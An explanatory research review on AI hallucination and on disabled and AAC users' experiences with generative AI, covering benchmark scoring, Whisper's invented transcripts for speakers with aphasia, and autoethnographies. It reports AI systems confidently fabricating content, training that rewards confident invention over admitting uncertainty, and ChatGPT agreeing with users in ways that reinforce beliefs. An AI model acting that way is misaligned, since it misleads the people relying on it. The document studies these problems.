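A model that cannot tell a real birthday from a false one will write false ones, even if every statement in its training text is true. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact result subtracts two corrections, which are usually small for facts like birthdays. The result applies to models after their first stage of training, when their probabilities still match the text closely. An AAC user's private life, such as the name of her sister's dog, usually doesn't appear in the training text at all.

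Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, it earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

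They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. The same 30% guess now scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average, so the model scores higher by declining to answer.

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training models on human ratings can also reward them for confidently inventing content, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

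Researchers disagree about whether it is possible to eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucination by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. However, such a system would be useless for conversation.

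A tool that must offer four or five complete sentences has no obvious place for "I don't know". It could display "Order or cancel?" instead, but the user would then have to make one more selection. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for requests for clarification either.

### How often current models make things up

The best current models invent facts much less often than those of a year ago. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields including law, health and software. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives none when the model declines to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. In the original version, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and about 49%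 wrongly. The newer version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger.

The published "hallucination rate" is a different number and easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, so they nearly always decline to answer when they don't know. Fable 5.2 failed to get 21% of questions right and gave wrong answers to 12%, so its rate would be above 50%. A low rate does not require much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%.

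*PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models, most of them small and open, on concepts that do not exist. The models invented an answer 33% of the time when asked what such a concept means, compared with 16% when asked whether it exists. Gemma 3 had the highest overall rate of invention at 73% and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest at 7%, but models that declined more often on invented concepts also tended to decline on real ones. An AAC user with a private nickname or a family word is poorly served both by a model that invents a meaning for it and by one that declines to answer.

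All these tests have an answer key. They are useful for judging a chatbot that explains a hospital letter, but a model could score perfectly on them and still, when speaking for someone, order a coffee that person didn't ask for.

### Whisper and speakers with aphasia

The best-documented case of invented content affecting disabled people involves transcripts produced by Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested the 2023 versions on recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews. In the recordings, people with aphasia and a comparison group without it talked about their lives, described pictures and retold stories such as Cinderella.

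The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. Of these, 5,335 came from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the comparison group. They ran every segment through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked those by hand. This method would have missed any invented text that was the same in both runs, so their count is probably too low.

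Confirmed hallucinations appeared in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the comparison group. When the groups were matched on age, education and other characteristics, the gap widened slightly, to 1.8% against 1.1%.

Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and the researchers classed 38% of them as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes appeared in 19%. After one speaker mentioned being scared of traffic, Whisper added that "some men are homeless". Hutchinson and colleagues found a similar association between homelessness and mental illness in online comments. Invented names, relationships or health conditions appeared in 13%. When one speaker mentioned three guys who took care of them, Whisper named two of the men, added an uncle and said the speaker commanded prison inmates. In 8%, the text imitated broadcasters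 or websites. For example, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" after "Cinderella danced with the prince and..." Many of the other inventions, such as phrases repeated in a loop, were less harmful.

### Do pauses explain the difference?

Koenecke and colleagues proposed that long pauses lead Whisper to generate text from background noise. This fits the formula, with sound in place of typed words. Silence gives little evidence for any particular sentence, so Whisper can output a phrase that is common in its training data. They also cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos, which might explain the thanks to viewers. But those reports are about GPT-4's training data, so they do not prove that Whisper itself learned from the videos.

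Speakers with aphasia were silent for 41% of the recording time on average, and the comparison group for 15%. Within each group, the difference in silence between segments with and without hallucinations was much smaller. For speakers with aphasia, segments with hallucinations were 42.4% silent and the others 40.6%. More silence still predicted more hallucinations in a statistical model that included word count and personal characteristics. By that estimate, going from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Pauses therefore probably explain part of the gap in hallucinations between the groups, but not all of it.

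In a second study, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, the same team (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared how six commercial services transcribed longer recordings in October 2023. They confirmed 56 hallucinations, all from Whisper, and 53 of them involved speakers with aphasia. Pauses predicted hallucination, but even after allowing for pauses and background noise, the odds were about 4.5 times as high for speakers with aphasia.

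The other five services also had no comparable hallucinations in the first study, but that result covers only the 187 segments on which Whisper had failed. All six services had a higher *word error rate* for speakers with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It counts an invented medicine the same way as a harmless repeated word, so a service with a low average rate can still produce a dangerous transcript. Mei and colleagues cite reporting that a medical tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million doctor visits.

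A transcript can also record what someone meant to say rather than their exact words. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia how software should transcribe a sentence full of false starts. All six chose the shortest version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", because it best reflected what they had meant to say. But a speech therapist tracking their recovery might need a transcript with every repetition.

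### Later tests and fixes

The spring 2023 rates no longer describe Whisper. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, after an update, only 12 still produced hallucinations. In the spring, about 83% of the transcripts of those segments had contained invented text, so chance cannot explain such a large drop. Nine of the 12 came from speakers with aphasia. The researchers also tested a separate random sample of 250 segments and found one new hallucination.

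Whisper can still invent text when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested three versions on 1,810 clips of music, room tone and other sounds without speech, and Whisper still wrote sentences. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a hallucination rate of 40% on such audio for the large-v3 version. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 87% for the same version on its own test set. The rate evidently depends heavily on the test.

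Aparin and colleagues found patterns in Whisper's internal activity that distinguish audio likely to trigger invented text. They cut the rate of invented text from 87% to 27% by shifting that activity while the model ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a simpler approach, which is to collect the phrases Whisper most often invents and remove them from transcripts. This can catch "Thank you for watching!", but not a one-off invention such as the uncle and the prison inmates.

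*Calm-Whisper* (2025), which presents a fix for audio without speech, argues that reviewers can usually recognise and remove the text Whisper invents during speech. Reviewers don't have time to do this for live captions, and a speaker with aphasia may have trouble reading the transcript. Clips without speech are also an easier test than speech with pauses, because the correct transcript is empty. In the first Whisper study, the average segment from a speaker with aphasia contained 6.8 seconds without speech, and Whisper had to ignore those seconds without losing the words around them.

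## What did disabled researchers find when they used these systems themselves?

Disabled researchers who studied their own everyday use of generative AI, a method called autoethnography, found it most helpful when they could easily check its output. They also noticed problems that a short laboratory test would probably miss. For example, one man stopped telling certain jokes because his communication app was saving them.

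### What first-person research can show

In an autoethnography, the user is also the researcher, so they can recognise when a fluent, plausible suggestion is wrong and write down what they had wanted to say. They can also report things they decided not to say, which a log would not record.

The method also covers more of ordinary life than a laboratory study, where a participant may spend an hour typing sentences that somebody else chose. A researcher who lives with a tool for months uses it in bars, airports and work meetings, and is still using it after the novelty has worn off.

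In *I Am Human, Just Like You*, Le (2024) wrote about her own experience as a neurodivergent researcher (the term covers autism, ADHD, dyslexia and similar differences). She cites earlier work that describes autoethnography, the study of one's own experience, as an accessible method for people who face physical or cultural obstacles associated with a disability.

The main weakness of autoethnography is that a handful of people cannot show how common a problem is. *CGM-Led Multimodal Tracking with Chatbot Support* (2025), an autoethnography about health tracking, notes continuing criticism of the method's rigour and of how far its results apply to other people. *Living Without a Mobile Phone* (2018) mentions the researcher Gaver's reply that readers can draw their own lessons from one person's experience.

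That reply works for some claims. If one AAC user stops joking because an app logs the jokes, logging can have this effect, and a designer doesn't need a second case to take it seriously. But it takes a larger study to find out how many users would react the same way.

People can also misjudge their own experience, so an outside check is useful. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), the blind first author worked with 12 sighted assistants to understand 24 digital 3D models. The author rated their confidence, and a sighted researcher scored clay replicas of the models. The author gave the highest confidence rating, 7, five times. All five replicas scored 7 for overall structure but 2 to 5 for their segments, so someone can be rightly confident about the general shape and still have the details wrong.

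### Seven researchers in spring 2023

In *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility*, Glazko, Yamagami and colleagues (2023) described their own use of generative AI from March to early June 2023. The seven accessibility researchers, at the University of Washington, included people who were blind, hard of hearing, neurodivergent or chronically ill, and people without disabilities. They looked for chances to use tools such as GPT-4, Midjourney and ChatPDF to meet real needs, wrote up their attempts in a shared document and met every week. At the end, a second team member labelled the themes in each person's notes.

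To protect privacy, the researchers presented the results as stories about seven invented characters, using real quotations from their notes. Mia and Ally each combine two people's experiences, while Sam is based on one person. The stories don't show how often each thing happened, and because the tools are more than three years old, they are poor evidence of what current models get wrong. The stories are still useful for showing when a person could catch a mistake.

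Mia has a chronic illness that causes brain fog, which makes it hard to process text. For help with research papers, Mia tried ChatPDF, a service that answers questions about a document. Its answers were occasionally excellent but often completely wrong, and it once output that a paper did not contain something that was there.

A subtler error appeared in a summary of a paper Mia knew very well. The summary implied that designers should consult caregivers as proxies for chronically ill people, which the paper had not argued. This hallucination was also ableist, because it treated caregivers as a suitable substitute for the ill people themselves.

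Mia had more success using AI for references. GPT-4 and Bing turned web pages into formatted entries. Some entries had invented details or were the wrong type, but Mia found correcting them much easier than starting from scratch. Mia didn't use AI to write prose, because making the text sound right took longer than writing it without AI.

Sam is autistic and spent a lot of time worrying about whether to send casual messages at work. GPT-4 rewrote them in a confident, concise tone, and Sam felt "immense relief". Grammarly, a program that checks writing, rated the new versions as clearer and more engaging. But trusted peers who saw both versions often preferred the originals and called the rewrites "robotic". Sam still preferred the rewrites, because working with the AI gave Sam more confidence than writing alone.

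It is hard to say who was right. The rewrites worked if Sam's main problem was getting a message sent at all, but they may have made things worse if the aim was to sound friendly to colleagues. Glazko and colleagues do not report how many messages the peers compared, so the story shows only that a user's judgment, a readability score and the recipients' judgment can differ.

Ally has aphantasia, which means she cannot picture things in her mind. She gave Midjourney, an image generator, a passage from a favourite novel and was delighted to see the house the passage described. Midjourney also produced useful sketches for a crochet project. Then she needed an illustration for a proposal and asked for a "group of people with a variety of disabilities looking happy".

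Midjourney's images left out many disabilities and got assistive equipment wrong. However Ally reworded her request, Midjourney could "only represent disabled happiness as attending a party", and she never got a picture good enough to use. Glazko and colleagues note that she may have had trouble partly because she had a particular picture in mind, which could happen with any subject. That might explain a disagreement over style, but not the incorrectly drawn equipment.

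### When checking needs the missing ability

From these experiences, Glazko and colleagues concluded that AI was least useful when checking its output required "the same or a similar accommodation" to the one it was supposed to provide. Mia wanted a summary because reading was difficult, but had to read the paper to check it. Jay, a blind software developer in another of the stories, used AI to write code for a chart. He could check the code with a screen reader but could not see the chart, and a colleague told him the chart made no sense.

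AI helped more when its output was hard to produce but easy to check. Mia could compare a reference with the web page one field at a time. Sam could read a family language fairly well but not write it, and so could tell that ChatGPT's holiday greeting was friendlier and more natural than Google Translate's usual stiff translations.

The same reasoning applies to communication aids, although this team did not study them. A person with ALS who types with her eyes may find it exhausting to write a sentence but easy to read one, so she can check a suggestion quickly. A man with aphasia who asks a chatbot to simplify a hospital letter needs language both to understand the letter and to check the simpler version.

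Biased errors are harder to catch because they can match what the reviewer already believes. Mia knew the paper and so noticed the false advice about caregivers. Someone who assumed that caregivers usually know best might have found the advice sensible and not checked it. Glazko and colleagues raise this concern but did not test it, for instance by giving the summary to readers with different beliefs. It is plausible, and it means that a second reviewer who shares the first reviewer's assumption may not help much.

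### Tiredness and loss of voice

A person's ability to check output also changes from day to day. In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI “Power Users”*, Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025) followed eight neurodivergent researchers and technologists who were also co-authors. Each kept a diary for a month between March and July 2024 and then completed an interview.

One researcher wrote that passing on AI output without the energy to check it could make them "look like a clown", and admitted to having taken that risk. They described using AI in "survival mode", when they were tired and slow and still had a paper to understand with a class starting in 20 minutes. People may therefore rely on AI summaries most when they are least able to check them.

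The diaries also contained more complaints about voice than about mistakes, with the team applying the label "inauthentic voice" 14 times and "error in output" six times. Isaiah, a character based on seven diary reflections, speaks English as a second language and asked AI to help with an email to a professor. Isaiah had to adjust the text many times, and Glazko, Cha and colleagues quote the complaint that the AI "took away my entire voice". A text message to a friend had the same problem. One author questioned whether help that erased their cultural and linguistic identity was "really access".

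Others were happier with the changes. Sanya, another composite character, has difficulty expressing emotions and found that the AI's words sometimes described his feelings better than his own. Two white authors said that working with AI taught them to communicate more clearly. Eight people are too few to show how race affects these experiences, but the complaints fit the wider concern about homogenisation.

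Overall, the team labelled 41 experiences as good, 22 as bad and 14 as mixed. These figures probably make the technology look better than it is, because every author had studied computer science and the team only accepted people who had used generative AI consistently for at least three months, which leaves out anyone who had tried it and given up.

The researchers used one customised version of ChatGPT to collect the diaries and another to conduct the interviews, so that they could describe sensitive experiences anonymously. The interview version was not entirely reliable, and skipped 22 of the 54 questions when one researcher complained that they were repetitive.

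### Logging one person's conversations

Personalisation could prevent this loss of voice. In *I, Robot?*, Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech, and three colleagues trained a model on Weinberg's messages. A neuro-motor disease affected his speech when he was a teenager, and he has used AAC full-time for more than ten years. He usually types in large letters on his phone and shows people the screen, so that he can convey tone with his face.

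From November 2024 to May 2025, he typed his side of face-to-face conversations into an app modelled on the iPhone's Notes app. It stored 19,764 messages, averaging 8.5 words each. They ranged from drink orders on a plane to a 377-word update at a lab meeting. The app did not record what other people said.

Within two weeks, Weinberg noticed that he was censoring himself. He swore less, avoided gossiping with the doorman and held back some of his dark humour. At first he did this automatically, but later he sometimes avoided a joke because he didn't want the model to learn it. Once he went back to the ordinary Notes app to complain about a neighbour because he didn't want a record of what he said.

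He also tried to divide the log into separate conversations, but this was impractical because marking each change distracted him from the people he was talking to. In one evening at a bar, he might discuss guitar chords, ask about a friend's sick father and then argue about philosophy with someone else. He grouped the messages by day instead. Because the team had no reliable way to tell where a conversation began, they later gave the model only the message he was typing.

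### Training the model

Before training, the team removed messages that Weinberg did not want to disclose. A standard toxicity filter removed 269 messages, or 1.4% of the total. Privacy was one reason, since training meant uploading the messages to OpenAI. Weinberg also didn't trust a model to swear or make dark jokes at the right moment, and preferred to do both himself.

The 1.4% that the filter removed understates how much of his personality was missing, because it doesn't include the jokes he never typed. The team describes the resulting model as socially "well-behaved" and says it reflected only the "good" part of his identity.

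They then compared several language models by having them complete phrases such as "my research is". Weinberg chose GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, because it sounded most like him. Some of the others were too generic or did not handle his mixture of English and Spanish well. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a narrower set of examples, cost about $120.

The team turned each message into several examples. "Hello, how are you?" produced three:

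- After "hello," the model had to predict "how are you?"
- After "hello, how" it had to predict "are you?"
- After "hello, how are" it had to predict "you?"

A message of n words therefore gives n − 1 examples, and its last word is part of the answer in every one. The team deliberately *overfitted* the model, training it to match these examples so closely that it picked up their particular wording. It was 81% accurate on the training examples and 40% accurate on examples they had held back.

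Overfitting helped the model imitate Weinberg's style but probably also made it more likely to repeat private details. A family event he mentioned once, at the end of a 12-word message, could appear in as many as 11 training examples.

### Three months of daily use

Weinberg used the finished app as his main communication aid from June to August 2025. Almost every time he pressed the space bar, the model generated a possible continuation of his message, which appeared after the cursor. He could accept all of it or only the words up to a point he chose, or keep typing to make it disappear.

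He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. A suggestion appeared after nearly every word, and he could ignore it if he already knew what to type, so messages without an accepted suggestion don't count as errors. When he accepted one, he most often took a single word, though the average was 7.5 words and the maximum 55. If his messages were about as long as in the first phase, the model supplied roughly 2% of his words.

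How useful it was depended heavily on the situation:

| Situation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Helping a friend debug code | In 66 of 68 messages the model hallucinated or suggested irrelevant steps. Weinberg rejected 738 suggestions and accepted five words in total. |
| Over two hours at an airport | He rejected all 130 suggestions. |
| Meeting at a technology company's research lab | He accepted nine suggestions in full, for a total of 74 words. |
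| Explaining his research to a new Venezuelan acquaintance | The model supplied 17 of the 25 words in a message. |
| Meeting two old classmates from school | The model supplied 1.7% of his words that day. |

The information available to the model partly explains the pattern. Weinberg often talks about his research, so his past messages were a good guide to how he would describe it. The next step in debugging depends on the code and on what the friend has just said, and the model had access to neither. At the airport, Weinberg was in a hurry and needed short, practical sentences, such as a question about the priority line.

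The model handled Weinberg's mixture of languages well. When he typed "Mi research es", it continued with "en human computer interaction". It also used Argentine slang, and suggested "doradito" to describe a pizza crust, the word he would have chosen. That word was not in his training messages, so the model must have learned it earlier. When a labmate didn't know what a knish was, the model suggested "a Jewish food that's basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes". Weinberg thought this was accurate and sounded like him.

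Sometimes he accepted a suggestion that he hadn't planned to say. When he was describing another researcher's project, the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses", which he kept because it was true and helpful. Over time, though, he noticed that the model pulled conversations towards familiar patterns and vocabulary, in this case a homogenisation towards his own past messages.

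The speed gain was modest. Weinberg averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but the speeds varied so much that this is weak evidence that suggestions made him faster. He may also have accepted more suggestions in messages that were easy to predict. Even without suggestions, he types about twice as fast as a typical AAC user, so he loses little time by ignoring a bad one. Someone who uses switch scanning has more to gain from a good suggestion and a stronger reason to settle for one that is almost right.

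### True details in the wrong place

Some of the most uncomfortable suggestions were accurate. The model suggested text about Weinberg's religious background when he introduced himself in an academic setting, and again when he chatted with a labmate about the weekend. When he told someone his family history, it filled in correct details that he had mentioned only once or twice in the training messages. He found this impressive but invasive.

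All of these suggestions would pass a check for false statements and most checks for offensive language. They also aren't stereotypes in the usual sense, because the model drew on facts about Weinberg himself. But it had no information about who was listening or what they already knew. Assistants that store facts about their users can make the same mistake. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), for example, describes an assistant that inserted its disabled first author's typing speed into unrelated emails.

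Weinberg's way of communicating made this worse, because people often read his screen while he types. They could see suggestions before he had accepted or rejected them, and sometimes mistook them for his own words. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Human moderation came too late, because the other person had already read the suggestion. Hiding the screen would have slowed the conversation, because people read along so that they can reply sooner.

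### How far the findings reach

The studies are too different to establish that personalisation replaces the problem of robotic messages with a privacy problem. The 2023 team used general tools and Weinberg used a personal model, but Weinberg did not spend a comparable period using an untrained model in the same app. Their tasks also differed, since Sam was rewriting finished messages and Weinberg was completing unfinished ones.

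The results fit the idea that checking works best when it relies on an ability the person has. Weinberg reads fluently and knew what he wanted to say, so he could reject hundreds of suggestions about debugging. In his diary, he rated his control over his own voice at an average of 3.94 out of 5. His team did not measure the effort of reading the suggestions, which could matter much more to someone who types with their eyes, because they cannot look at a suggestion and select the next letter at the same time.

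Weinberg's logs provide counts that the 2023 stories lack, but all 6,564 messages came from one person. He also helped design the app, chose the model and judged the results. A second researcher helped him group the diary entries into themes, which reduces the risk of a one-sided reading, but he alone did the ratings.

Neither study covers most people who use communication aids. The 2023 team does not describe any member as an AAC user. Weinberg uses a full on-screen keyboard and has only minor motor difficulties apart from his speech. *I, Robot?* limits its conclusions to literate users without cognitive impairments. A person with severe aphasia or a child who communicates with symbols would find it very hard to keep a written diary for months. Unless researchers adapt the method, for instance with pictures or recorded conversations, most first-person evidence will come from the users best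 able to catch a model's mistakes.

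## What do users of communication aids and autistic users say about AI-written messages?

In research studies, AAC users generally liked the time and effort that AI-written messages saved them, but wanted the words to sound like their own. Some accepted wording they had little say in when a late reply would have been useless. Autistic people who write with ChatGPT say they are relieved that they no longer have to work out the right tone alone, and some say they came to depend on the tool for every email.

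These accounts come from interviews, short tests and social media posts, and cover more people than the autoethnographies do.

### Turning one word into a reply

In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 AAC users tried live suggestions from a language model. They were 25 to 74 years old, and their input methods included eye gaze and switch scanning. The prototype, Speech Macros, could extend a short reply, answer personal questions using background information about the user, and turn a brief input into a request for help.

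If someone asked how it was going and the user typed "OK", the model might offer "It's going pretty OK", "I'm doing well, thanks" and two other replies. A slider controlled how much the four options varied. The options make different claims, since someone who types "OK" may not be doing well.

Participants expected such phrases to save them time, typing and mental effort. Most usually found the suggestions very or extremely useful, and they particularly liked the help requests, which they could use for daily tasks and medical matters. Occasionally none of the four options was any good.

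AAC users disliked replies that were too formal for the situation or had no personality, according to Borgula (2023), in *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities*. Valencia told Borgula that AAC users "really take pride in the authorship of their words", because those words show other people who they are. Standard English can also be the wrong style, for example when two bilingual friends want to talk in a mixture of Spanish and English.

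Privacy was another concern. A model that knew a user's medical history could make a doctor's appointment much quicker, but participants were wary of uploading that information without knowing where it would be stored. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants also feared people would think they lacked the ability to communicate or couldn't be bothered to try.

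The model is several generations old, so its stiff replies are poor evidence of how current models write. Users can now usually get a casual tone by asking for one. But current models still can't distinguish an "OK" that means "fine" from one that means "not great, but I don't want to talk about it".

### Jokes with a deadline

Jokes are hard to tell with a communication aid because they have to be quick and sound like the person telling them. Weinberg and colleagues interviewed seven AAC users about humour, then had five of them try four joke-writing interfaces. Tobias Weinberg, who later logged his own messages for *I, Robot?*, conducted the interviews using his own AAC device.

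Six of the seven participants said that there is only a short time in which a joke works. Four cared more about expressing themselves well, and three cared more about timing. All seven already made compromises without AI. One described having to "sacrifice what you would want to say" because it was too long, and several relied on stored phrases such as "ha!" The alternative to an AI suggestion is often a stored phrase or silence, and only sometimes the sentence the person would have written with enough time.

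All four interfaces transcribed the conversation through a microphone and sent it to an OpenAI model. They differed in how much the user could steer the result:

| Interface | What the user does | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Context bubbles | Selects remarks from the transcript, then keywords. Can edit the joke. | Best for timing and for matching what they meant, but nobody rated it helpful. |
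| Keywords | Selects from six words taken from the conversation. Can edit the joke. | Three of five said it matched their intention poorly. |
| Wizard | Selects keywords, then associations with them. The device speaks the chosen joke at once. | Three found it very helpful and two unhelpful. |
| Full-auto | Accepts the one joke on offer or asks for another. Can make small edits. | Three of the four who tried it found it effective. |

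Participants used each interface in a conversation of about 6 to 12 minutes with a researcher, who played a role. In one scene they looked for a party outfit, and in another they ordered a pizza. These scenes were suited to jokes, so they were easier than an ordinary conversation in which nobody expects a joke.

Context bubbles did well on timing even though they could take more clicks, because people could go straight to the remark they wanted to joke about. One participant picked out an earlier mix-up between a trench coat and a dinosaur costume. The model offered a line about a "wardrobe malfunction", and the participant added "... or is it?" to make it more sarcastic. But two others, who used a joystick and eye gaze, struggled to scroll through the transcript and never selected anything from it.

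Weinberg and colleagues conclude that AAC users will give up some control when timing is critical, and write that participants rated Full-auto more positively overall. Their evidence for this is limited. Of the four people who tried Full-auto, one asked for new jokes at least 24 times, used three of them after editing, and otherwise typed their own. Another typed everything himself, probably because his eye-gaze keyboard covered the suggestions. The support comes mainly from the other two, who liked Full-auto best because it was simple.

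One of those two has very limited fine motor control and an AAC device that could not connect to the internet. She had to indicate each choice to a researcher, who clicked it for her, so every extra option took her more time. When the researcher asked for her opinion of pineapple on pizza, she had the model generate the answer. The output described the taste as "a funky dance party in your mouth" and delicious, which may or may not be what she thinks. Afterwards she said the AI had matched her intention "and also influenced it".

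That answer makes more sense if the point of the joke was to take part in the conversation. In Maryland Today's *Should AI Tell a Joke With You—or for You?*, Weinberg explains that "the joke serves as a medium to keep the flow of conversation". A friend complaining about a warning light in an old car mostly wants company, so any reasonably funny reply will do if it comes before someone changes the subject.

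In Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait*, Gavin Clifton, a British author and AAC user, describes using Smartbox's Smart Prompt to turn a few keywords into relaxed banter. In response to people who worry that this makes him less authentic, he argues that the person who built every sentence letter by letter while others moved on "wasn't the authentic me", and that timing is part of his personality. He also writes songs with eye gaze and switches, without generative AI, and doesn't mind how long that takes. This is one person's view of one product, which he says he is still getting to know, but it suggests that the same user may want speed in some situations and full control in others, which the ratings don't capture.

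### Advice about tone

Many autistic people face a different difficulty. They can write a message but may be unsure what other people's messages imply, and readers may take their own messages as rude. Jang and colleagues (2024) studied how autistic people use language models for communication help at work. Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025) report in *NeuroBridge* that participants preferred the models to human colleagues because the models were more available, neutral and private.

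Those are good reasons even if the advice is no better than a colleague's. An employee who asks a colleague whether an email sounds rude also reveals that they couldn't tell. But preferring a chatbot doesn't show that its advice worked. A colleague may know that the manager receiving the email hates long introductions, while the chatbot can't take that into account unless the employee knows it too.

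Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about longer use in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*. They searched Reddit, X and Tumblr for posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. GPT-4o-mini filtered the 6,013 results, and two researchers checked a random sample of 162 posts. This left 3,984 posts. The first author read these and grouped them by theme, dropping any further posts about somebody else, so the number of first-person accounts is somewhat below 3,984.

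The researchers found 239 distinct kinds of comment about uses and benefits and 50 about risks. These numbers don't show that good experiences outnumber bad ones, since a single kind of comment could come from one person or hundreds. The people who posted identified themselves as autistic, and people with strong opinions are probably more likely to post.

Many pasted confusing messages into ChatGPT to find out what the sender meant, and also used it to soften their own messages. In a first draft to a colleague, one user wrote that they had contacted him three times in a week and that "my end users are furious". In ChatGPT's version, the user instead said that their part of the system was working correctly and asked the colleague to take the lead.

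Ma and colleagues present this as a success, and it probably did avoid an argument. However, a tool that tries to fix a blunt tone can also delete information. The part of the new message they quote mentions neither the three earlier attempts nor the angry users. If the full message left them out too, the colleague lost the two facts that showed how urgent the problem was.

### When ChatGPT does the masking

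*Masking* means suppressing autistic traits to fit in, which takes constant self-monitoring and is tiring. Some users valued ChatGPT because they didn't have to mask with it. One wrote that it "won't get offended if I reply too matter-of-factly".

When people use AI to write to others, it can do the masking for them, which Ma and colleagues call automated masking. One user got such good results that they used ChatGPT more and more, until they "couldn't even send an email" without asking it what to say. They described this as algorithms "interacting with people through me" and as "the ultimate masking". With each polite reply, they may have become more convinced that their own wording was inadequate.

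This harm is hard to see in any one message, because each email may be accurate, friendly and approved by its sender. It builds up over months, as colleagues get to know a style that isn't the writer's and the writer gets less practice at handling conversations without help. The posts show that this happens to some people, but not how often, or whether they would have masked just as much without ChatGPT.

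The rewriting also leaves all the work of adapting to the autistic person. Ma and colleagues cite other researchers' term "bias paradox" for supportive output that still treats non-autistic manners as correct. A user who asks for a friendlier email has partly agreed to that standard, but a user who asks only whether an email is clear has not, and may still get advice to add a greeting and an apology.

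### Agreement that can mislead

Ma and colleagues also warn that ChatGPT's tendency to agree with its users can reinforce false beliefs, including delusional ones. Their evidence for this is weaker than for masking. The posts they quote are mostly warnings to other users, such as "ChatGPT is coded to agree with you". One is from a person who had talked ChatGPT into calling itself "autism-adjacent", but none describes someone who became deluded.

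One user had ChatGPT produce a questionnaire based on diagnostic criteria and came away certain, "without a shadow of a doubt", of being autistic. The researchers list this as a benefit, though it may be the clearest example of the danger. The user may well be right. But if ChatGPT tends to confirm what people already suspect, its agreement is weak evidence, and the user was much more certain than the method could justify.

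The same problem can affect everyday messages. One user turned to ChatGPT to recognise manipulation and "subtle gaslighting" in what others wrote. If someone pastes in a colleague's ambiguous email and asks whether it is manipulative, a model that tends to agree with users may answer yes, based on only one email and one side of the story. The user could then misunderstand the colleague and reply accordingly.

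Some autistic users rejected ChatGPT because of its environmental effects or its use of other people's creative work. One wrote that they understood how it could help people who struggle with interaction, but had stopped using it.

### Teaching the other side

Haroon and colleagues tried the opposite approach and built a tool for non-autistic people. They based it on the *double empathy problem*, the idea that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people come from both sides, so both should adapt.

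In NeuroBridge, the user chats about a favourite topic with an AI character who is direct and takes language literally. The user drafts a message, and a model rewrites it in three ways, two of which could cause a misunderstanding. The user picks one to send. For example, if the user asks whether there is a way to speed up a piece of software, the character might ask whether they want specific methods or only want to know if it is possible. The tool then explains both readings and suggests a clearer question. Other exercises cover figures of speech, ambiguous emojis and direct remarks that non-autistic readers may find rude.

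Three autistic students advised on the design in three meetings. When they are unsure what someone means, they ask "Do you mean X or Y?" instead of guessing, and at their suggestion the character does the same. The researchers never mentioned autism in their instructions to the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to avoid bringing in the models' stereotypes.

The researchers recruited twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34 at Tufts University, who used the tool in sessions of about 90 minutes. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating was 5.8 for the statement that the tool helped them recognise differences in communication style, and 6.4 for the view that autism is a social difference that others need to understand. They also gave an average of 5.3 to the view that social skills training can benefit autistic people, so most had not concluded that only non-autistic people should adapt.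 The researchers did not measure these opinions beforehand, and no participant went on to talk to an autistic person as part of the study, so it is unclear how much the tool changed their opinions or whether it would improve a real conversation.

Some participants formed a stereotype. One judged the character's reading ability "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors literally. Others thought certain emojis were too simple for anyone to misread, although the autistic advisers had said simple-looking things can be confusing in context. Omitting the word "autism" from the instructions could not prevent this, because the participants knew who the character was meant to resemble.

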